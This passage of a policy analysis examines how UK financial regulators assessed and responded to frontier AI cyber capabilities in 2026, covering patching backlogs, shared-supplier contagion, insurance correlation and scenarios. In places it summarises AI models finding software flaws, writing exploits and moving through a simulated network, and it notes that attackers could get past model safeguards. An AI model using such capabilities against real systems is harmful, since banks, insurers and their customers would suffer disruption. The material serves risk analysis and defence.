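The joint statement includes most of these points. The authorities asked firms to fix vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", warned about systems that vendors no longer support, and counted open-source software among the risks from suppliers. The similarity is close enough that they very likely drew on Whitehouse's note, or on the NCSC advice behind it, for this part.

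AISI helped to write one of the NCSC's notes, probably the one on why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* announced a blog post written with the NCSC on three ways defenders could use AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and "automating mitigation and response". The announcement refers to AISI's research on simulated attacks but not to Mythos, so it may predate the model. CMORG's April statement contains nearly the same phrase about automating mitigation and response, and the joint statement also recommends automated, AI-enabled defences. AISI's work may therefore have shaped the advice on defence as well as the warning about attack.

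The remaining note was NCSC's *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026), dated 11 May in a feed entry. It was partly a warning against overreacting. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC told organisations that finding more flaws could leave them worse off if they had no way to sort and fix them. It said that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025, while the US government's catalogue of flaws used in attacks grew by about 400. Only around 40 of those were unknown when attackers first used them. The NCSC still considered patching known flaws and controlling access more important for most organisations than hunting for new flaws.

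In the same note, it wrote that AI models speed up skilled staff and do not replace them. Whitehouse, too, had warned about AI "when used by sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals". These descriptions don't quite match the joint statement's headline sentence, which compares a skilled practitioner with the models themselves. They would match better if the authorities meant that a skilled person can do more with a model than without one. The authorities didn't write that, though it would be a much easier claim to support.

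AISI was also more careful in its 13 May update, writing of a "growing potential" for AI's abilities to become real risks. None of these notes or posts contained a sentence the authorities could have copied.

### Anthropic and the Financial Stability Board

Anthropic also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among the G20 economies and which Bailey chairs. Palyekar and Parashuraman, citing the *Financial Times*, reported on 18 May that the company would discuss Mythos Preview with leading finance ministries and central banks after a request from Bailey. The law firm CMS told its clients in *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) that the joint statement followed this agreement.

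That order of events is possible but uncertain. The news appeared three days after the joint statement, and the agreement could have come before or after the statement. CMS's page describing the sequence is dated 1 May but covers events as late as 19 May, so it does not help settle the order. The briefing had not yet taken place on 18 May, so it cannot have been a source for the joint statement, though Anthropic may have told the Bank something while they were arranging the briefing.

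Bailey's request shows that he wanted to hear from the developer directly and saw the model as an international problem. It may also mean the Bank still had questions about what Mythos had found in financial systems. If so, the authorities issued their firm public warning while the governor was still gathering evidence.

### What officials later said they relied on

On 25 June the Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank, the FCA and the NCSC with questions about frontier AI. On 14 July it published its chair's letter to the FCA as *Correspondence to FCA on frontier AI models, dated 25 June 2026* (2026), alongside the Bank's reply. The NCSC replied on 16 July, and the committee published that reply on 2 September as *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026).

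In the Bank's reply, Bailey said the Bank had spoken to regulated firms about their defences, drawn on AISI's guidance and expertise, received threat intelligence from the NCSC, and dealt directly with leading AI companies. He did not say which source supplied which part of the Bank's assessment, or when. The letter's footnotes cite AISI and Anthropic, but only on a few points.

AISI and the AI companies are the most likely sources of the claim about skilled practitioners. Supervisors can learn from a bank how quickly it installs patches, but not how well a model hacks. Threat intelligence shows what attackers are doing, but Bailey wrote that people seemed to have used the models mainly for defence.

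It would matter whether the authorities relied more on AISI or on Anthropic, because AISI is independent of the developers and Anthropic had a product to promote. The comparison with skilled humans in Anthropic's April announcement is closer to the authorities' sentence than anything in AISI's 13 May update. But AISI's tests have a "practitioner" level, so officials could also have drawn the comparison from those. The Bank was in contact with both organisations, and Bailey's letter does not establish which one the wording came from.

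## How AI-driven attacks could disrupt banks and insurers

AISI and the developers measured what models could do to software, and the authorities then had to work out how that could affect the financial system. Their joint statement covered this in one sentence. The FPC set out the reasoning nearly eight weeks later, in the third section of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July.

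### From a software flaw to a loss of confidence

If attackers have AI models that find software flaws faster, firms have less time to install a patch before someone exploits the flaw. Some attacks could then succeed, or a firm could shut down a system as a precaution. If other firms depend on that system, their payments or trades could stop too. If nobody can tell how far the damage goes, customers and investors may lose confidence even in firms that were not attacked.

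Suppose ten banks use the same supplier to process wage payments, and an attacker breaks into the supplier's systems at the end of the month. The supplier shuts them down to contain the attack, and millions of people don't get their wages on payday. If the failure also leaves a large bank able to receive payments but not send them, money builds up in its account while other banks run short. Customers of an eleventh bank, which has no problems of its own, see the news and start moving their savings elsewhere.

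The FPC expected severe disruption to spread through payments, trading, clearing (working out who owes what after a trade) and settlement (the final exchange of money and assets). It also described how attacks on companies outside finance could affect the financial system. Banks depend on energy and telecoms companies, so an attack on them could stop a bank's services. An attack on a manufacturer's suppliers could interrupt the manufacturer's income and leave it unable to repay its loans.

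The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this chain. Mozilla's fixes and Anthropic's exploit tests support the claims that vulnerabilities can be found faster and that firms have less time to patch them. For the later steps, the FPC relied on scenarios, without an example of an AI-driven attack that had interrupted payments. Those steps are still plausible, because ordinary cyber attacks and failed updates can already cause outages. In a Bank survey conducted before the newest models came out, 82% of respondents named cyber attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system.

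Other financial authorities reached similar conclusions. In a note for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argued that the main danger was the scale at which AI could spread attacks through common technologies, more than new types of attack. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, describes a "collapse of defensive time buffers" and the exposures that firms share. Its appendix includes an AISI figure on model performance, so the European and British authorities were partly relying on the same tests. Their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence about what the models can do.

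### Why old systems and shared suppliers matter

Suppliers eventually stop writing patches for old software, so any flaw a model finds in it after that may never be fixed. A bank can instead replace the system, cut it off from the rest of the network or restrict who can use it. Replacing a system that holds customer accounts is slow and risky, so the decision usually belongs to the board. The authorities' joint statement therefore covers end-of-life systems under investment decisions rather than patching.

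Open-source components are a risk partly because a bank may not know that its software contains them. A bank might buy a payments program, a document viewer and a customer app from three suppliers that all use the same free encryption library. A single flaw in that library would expose all three products. The bank also can't do much to hurry the volunteers who maintain the library. By late May, such maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

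Shared technology providers concentrate the risk further. If 20 banks all use one provider, an attacker may need only a single break-in to disrupt them all, rather than having to break into 20 separate networks. The law firm CMS cited a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that 48% of data breaches involved a third party, up 60% from the year before, which implies an earlier share of about 30%. That figure covers breaches in general, so it shows how much organisations depend on their suppliers but is weak evidence about AI.

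Banks may also spend too little on preventing this kind of failure. A bank pays the full cost of better security, but part of the benefit goes to other firms that its failure would have harmed. Adrian and colleagues gave limited private incentives as one reason for governments and companies to work together on cyber risk.

The FPC was particularly worried about smaller shared suppliers, which may have weaker defences than a large cloud company. The Critical Third Parties regime may not cover them. UK Finance told its members that the Bank expected resilience from other important suppliers too. Smaller financial firms often have simpler systems because they buy most of their software, but they have fewer people to install and test what their suppliers send them.

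### How patching becomes a risk

The flaws that defenders find with frontier models could disrupt banks even if no attacker ever used the models. Bailey wrote to the Treasury Committee that a much larger flow of vulnerabilities could become a source of systemic risk "absent malicious use". Each fix changes a working system, and a bad change can stop a service just as an attack can.

Fixing a flaw also takes much longer than installing an update on a phone. The bank has to check that the flaw is real, decide how serious it is, work out which systems and services it affects, and assign it to a team. The team then writes or obtains a fix, tests it and installs it without interrupting service to customers. An AI model may speed up the first step but not the others.

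Consider an invented bank that fixes 200 flaws a week and used to receive about 200. Better AI tools raise the number it receives to 260. If *a* is the number of flaws arriving each week, *f* the number the bank fixes and B₀ the backlog at the start, the backlog after *t* weeks is

B(t) = B₀ + (a − f) × t

The bank starts with no backlog and falls behind by 60 flaws a week, so 780 are waiting after 13 weeks. If it fixes them in order of arrival, a new flaw then waits nearly four weeks (780 ÷ 200) for a fix.

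The bank hires more engineers and now fixes 300 flaws a week. The backlog shrinks by 40 a week and takes another 19 or 20 weeks to clear. But the bank is also making 50% more changes. Suppose each flaw needs its own change and one change in 500 causes an outage. The bank would expect about five outages in 13 weeks at 200 changes a week, and about eight at 300. If hurried testing doubled the failure rate to one in 250, it would expect nearly 16.

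Real banks can soften this trade-off by installing many fixes together, as Firefox users did when one release repaired 271 flaws. This means fewer changes, but it makes a failed update harder to diagnose. Banks can also fix the most dangerous flaws first. If only 13 of the 260 flaws arriving each week gave an attacker a realistic way in, the invented bank could fix those within days and leave the rest for later.

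AI makes it harder to decide which flaws to fix first. In a review published on 2 September, the FCA reported that several firms testing frontier models had found that the models could combine lower-rated flaws into a route an attacker could use. A bank that sorts flaws by severity rating alone might leave every part of such a route at the bottom of its list. Some firms had started to rank flaws by the disruption a whole route could cause.

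Above all, the firms reported that they were finding flaws faster than they could respond to them. Even after experts had rejected a substantial share of a model's findings, the genuine ones put considerable pressure on the teams that fix and test software. This is good evidence of a bottleneck because it comes from firms doing the work. But the FCA gave no figures for backlogs or outages, so the size of the problem is unclear.

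Suppliers can add to the patching workload at short notice. Palo Alto Networks' May update covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five usually, according to the Bank's July report.

### The FPC's three factors and three scenarios

In July the FPC judged that the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how quickly AI capabilities improve further, how far they spread to malicious actors, and how quickly and effectively firms adapt their defences (Bank of England, record of the June meeting).

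Further gains in AI capability could help attackers or defenders, but the FPC thought attackers would benefit more if models overcame their current limits. An attacker needs only one flaw that everyone else has missed, while a defender has to deal with all the serious ones, including those in suppliers' software.

The FPC expected restricted access and high running costs to delay misuse but not prevent it. Attackers could get past safeguards, take over a legitimate user's account, steal a model or wait for open-weight models, which the FPC estimated were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It said these cheaper models might become practical for attacks before they had fully caught up.

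How quickly firms adapt depends on their whole process for fixing flaws, so buying access to a good model is not enough. As attackers get faster, the delay from each manual step puts a firm at greater risk.

The FPC combined the factors into three scenarios:

| | Best case | Alternative case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No rapid gains in attack | Improves, but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets alone | Improves rapidly, including in attack |
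| Firms' adaptation | Fast enough to stay ahead | Good at large firms, uneven elsewhere | Too slow |
| Attackers' access | Spreads slowly | Not specified | Spreads quickly through leaks or open-weight models |
| Backlog of known flaws | Broadly stable | No rapid rise at firms themselves | Rises sharply |
| Main danger | Constant patching and reliance on a few AI companies | One supplier's failure disrupts many firms | Attacks on several firms or suppliers at once |

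The FPC called these scenarios indicative and gave no probabilities. Even in the best case, firms would have to patch much more than before, move staff and money away from other projects, and perhaps depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence. The American restriction of June 2026 had just shown how suddenly a British firm could lose access to such a company's models.

The alternative case, an attack on a shared supplier, best fits the evidence available in July. Models could break into small, undefended networks, but nobody had shown that they could reliably defeat a well-defended bank. An attacker who can break into one poorly defended supplier could disrupt several such banks at once without breaching any of them. The supplier might cause nearly as much disruption by shutting down its own service as a precaution.

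In the worst case, firms are so far behind that attackers could exploit the same or similar flaws at several of them at once. Firms might install emergency patches without testing them properly, and suppliers might be unable to help all their customers at the same time. This is the scenario in which the FPC saw a materially higher risk of a system-wide cyber event.

The best case has become less likely since July. It required models not to gain offensive abilities rapidly, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's hardened network in every finished run. In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC said that growing capabilities in AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also judged that the UK financial system had remained resilient, so the greater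 capability had not yet produced the kind of crisis described in its worst case.

### The evidence behind the five areas of action

The joint statement groups its advice under five headings. The authorities explained the connection to AI most clearly for vulnerabilities and for protection, where they recommended automated defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks. For the other three headings, the link to a particular finding in the table below is inferred from what was public by 15 May.

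| Area | What the authorities asked of firms | Capability finding that best supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Boards should understand the risk and fund the response, including for old systems | AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling in months |
| Vulnerabilities | Sort and fix flaws faster, more often and at scale | Mythos Preview found 271 flaws fixed in one Firefox release and wrote exploits for known Linux flaws |
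| Third parties | Know which outside software and services the firm uses, and be ready to fix flaws in them | Anthropic reported flaws in every major operating system and browser, and in widely used open-source software |
| Protection | Limit access, secure networks and data, and consider AI-enabled defences | Models moved between machines and stole passwords on AISI's simulated company network |
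| Response and recovery | Restore services quickly after disruption | The newer Mythos Preview completed that whole attack in six of ten runs |

The evidence matches the warning most closely on vulnerabilities, because the models had found real flaws in software that banks use. Boards that review their security budgets only once a year also have a clear reason to worry about AI abilities that double every few months.

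The evidence for the protection measures is less direct. In AISI's simulated attack, the model had to find passwords and move between sections of the network. Tight limits on each account and better separation between sections would obstruct those steps. But AISI had not tested how much such controls would slow the models, and there was no public evidence in May that AI-enabled defences could keep up with the models.

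Recovery depends least on what the newest models can do. The authorities referred firms to practices that the Bank, PRA and FCA had published in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A bank needs much the same ability to rebuild its systems after a ransomware attack whether a person or a model planned the attack. Bailey argued in July that firms should prepare for worse cases than before because AI made severe and fast-moving disruption more plausible.

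### Insurers' two exposures

AI-driven attacks can harm insurers by breaching their own systems or by hitting their customers, which can produce many claims at once. Officials said a fair amount about losses from breaches of insurers' systems but very little about losses from claims.

Insurers' systems hold medical histories, bank details and claims records, which an attacker could steal or lock. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* that the joint statement and the guidance regulators proposed in November both cover insurers. McGee (2026), in *Regulators set cyber expectations as attacks increase*, told insurance professionals that the guidance should help insurers prepare for and recover from cyber incidents.

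Banks and insurers differ in how quickly an interruption does harm, though the discussion so far has treated them much alike. If a large bank stops making payments, customers and other banks notice within hours. Most home insurance claims could wait a few days, but pensioners who rely on an insurer for a monthly income could not wait that long. Neither the joint statement nor Bailey's letter discusses such differences.

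Claims on cyber policies raise a different question, because insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 cyber policies, each with a 2% chance of a £1 million claim in a year. It expects to pay £20 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total usually strays from that figure, is about £4.4 million. For *n* policies with a claim probability *p*, a correlation ρ between any two of them and claims of £1 million each, the standard deviation in millions of pounds is

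√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of only 0.05 raises it to about £32 million, seven times as much. The expected total stays the same, but very bad years become far more likely. If 300 of the customers used the same cloud provider and all claimed after one attack on it, the insurer would owe £300 million, 15 times its expected annual payout.

Frontier models could raise that correlation. A model that finds a flaw in widely used software and writes a working exploit could help an attacker reach hundreds of insured companies before they install a patch. The FPC's alternative scenario, in which one supplier's failure disrupts many firms, would be such an event. The FPC traced the damage through payments, trading and banks' balance sheets but did not include a wave of insurance claims.

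Insurers took the risk of simultaneous losses from cyber attacks seriously long before Mythos. Since 2017, the PRA has had specific expectations for how insurers manage losses on cyber policies. Lloyd's of London, a specialist insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies sold there to exclude losses from the most serious state-backed attacks since 2023. In October 2023, Lloyd's published a hypothetical scenario in which an attack on a major payments system cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. None of these measures includes an estimate of how much the 2026 models add to the risk.

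The exclusion for state-backed attacks may also become harder to apply. An insurer can rely on it only if someone establishes that a state was behind the attack. An attack's sophistication will be weaker evidence of state involvement once ordinary criminals can use AI models to carry out similar attacks.

The joint statement's only mention of insurance is a request that firms "consider whether they have appropriate insurance in place". This treats banks and insurers as buyers of cover and does not address the effect on companies that sell it. The FPC omitted this request when it restated the five areas in July. The authorities therefore made about as strong a case that AI threatens insurers' own operations as they did for banks, but they barely argued that it threatens insurers' solvency through cyber claims.

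This omission also matters to banks, because insurers that suffered or feared heavy losses could raise prices or exclude more kinds of attack. A bank might then have less cover just as the risk grew. Insurance is also a poor substitute for the other measures in the statement, because it pays out only after a loss and cannot restore an interrupted payment service.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

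Frontier models could leave banks safer overall. A software maker can give a model the complete source code, explain how the system should work and let the model run openly for days. An outside attacker often has to work without the code or avoid detection. When the maker fixes a flaw in a widely used program, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against anyone who installs the update.

Defenders also had a head start. The Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (spring 2026) described Project Glasswing as a way to develop defences before any wider release. It presented this as something that could reduce some risks, but did not present restricted access as enough on its own to contain the danger to the whole system. British banks still did not have Mythos at the end of May, so they benefited from the project only indirectly.

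By July the newest models had apparently done more good than harm, and Bailey told MPs that many financial firms were already defending themselves with the latest AI they could get. If old software contains a limited number of serious flaws and defenders find most of them first, the surge in patches could be temporary.

The FPC advised firms not to count on that. New code brings new flaws, and better models may find old ones that earlier models missed. Curl released a record batch of fixes in June and planned a larger one for October, so there was little sign that flaws were running out.

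A bigger problem for defenders is that they still have to fix a flaw after finding it. As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers needed 30 days to build an exploit after a patch came out, and a bank took 20 days to install the patch. The bank would be protected ten days before the exploit was ready. If AI cut the attackers' time to one day, the bank would be exposed for nine days even if it halved its own time to ten. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built a complex exploit for a known flaw in under a day.

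Firms' experience so far supports this concern. In the FCA's September review, they said the value they got from frontier AI depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and people around it. Without those, a model could produce large numbers of technically possible findings that staff struggled to check or act on. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, an article on harness engineering, gives practical advice on building the software around a model so firms can use it for cyber defence in a controlled way.

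Defenders probably have the advantage in finding flaws in their own software, at least while the best models remain restricted. Keeping it will depend on how fast they can install fixes safely. Large software companies and banks will also benefit more than small firms, because they can hire people to act on what a model finds. A small payments firm may mainly get a longer list of updates to install. The FPC acknowledged this difference in July when it supported shared defences for smaller firms and welcomed plans by the intelligence agency GCHQ for a national system that would use AI to defend against attacks at machine speed.

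### Guidance since the joint statement

Over the following six months, the authorities and the industry expanded the short May text into more detailed advice. CMORG's early June guidance went furthest on patching times. According to A&O Shearman, CMORG said that, besides the move from weeks to days, some fixes might have to come within hours, with speed balanced against the effect on services.

Fixing every flaw within two days would be demanding for the invented bank. With 260 flaws arriving each week, it could have no more than about 74 waiting at any time, but it had 780. A bank could realistically meet such a target only for its most dangerous flaws, and CMORG asked firms to set targets according to risk.

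FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that CMORG told firms to agree in advance how they would approve urgent fixes and how much service interruption they would accept to close a flaw quickly. Firms that could not patch at once should use other controls, such as blocking outside access to the affected system. CMORG also advised firms to plan for coordinated patching across connected systems, since one bank's fix may break its connection to another bank.

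CMORG also treated defensive AI as a source of risk. It advised firms to assume their AI tools had privileged access, limit what those tools could do, and design automated agents to "fail safely". An agent that can disconnect a suspicious computer in seconds could also disconnect a payments server by mistake.

By July the Bank was asking whether firms' ability to recover was good enough. Bailey described two additions that the Bank was considering, but had not required, for the most important systems. One was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls everything on empty machines in an isolated environment because it can no longer trust its existing systems. The other was a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service while the main system was down.

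*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a letter that Bailey, as the Board's chair, sent to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. Bailey warned that frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because firms depend on a few large service providers. He called for stronger recovery capabilities, including the ability to rebuild systems from bare metal, and for plans to handle disruption at several firms at once.

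The letter repeats, with the same caution, much of what he told the Treasury Committee in July. It therefore shows the British analysis reaching a wider audience more than it adds new evidence.

On 19 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on general cyber resilience and a separate set of practices on AI. The draft guidance explains how existing rules apply and is open for consultation until 26 February 2027. Financial News reported that the consultation does not cover the AI practices.

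In the AI practices, the regulators wrote that recent developments were reducing the money, skill and time attackers needed, and that advanced systems could let them exploit flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months. This is more useful to a bank than the May claim because it describes what attackers need and how long the bank has to react.

The regulators advised firms to move from periodic checks to "exposure management", a continuous search for weaknesses that attackers could use, starting with internet-facing systems. They encouraged hot patching, which installs fixes automatically without stopping the service, so firms face less of a trade-off between speed and reliability. They also cautioned that an AI system can give different answers when it checks the same software twice, and that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence".

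By then firms largely shared the authorities' concern. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years, and 64% said awareness of frontier AI had increased management attention most in patching and handling vulnerabilities. These answers do not show how many AI-driven attacks the firms had faced.

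Reported cyber incidents were also rising. The FCA received 38 reports in October 2026, according to *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar* (Colliander, 2026). *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* (Seers, 2026) reported that this was more than 50% above the previous peak, 18 months earlier. That peak must have been about 25 reports, so the monthly count was roughly 13 higher. The count includes attacks of every kind, and a rise that small could have many causes besides AI.
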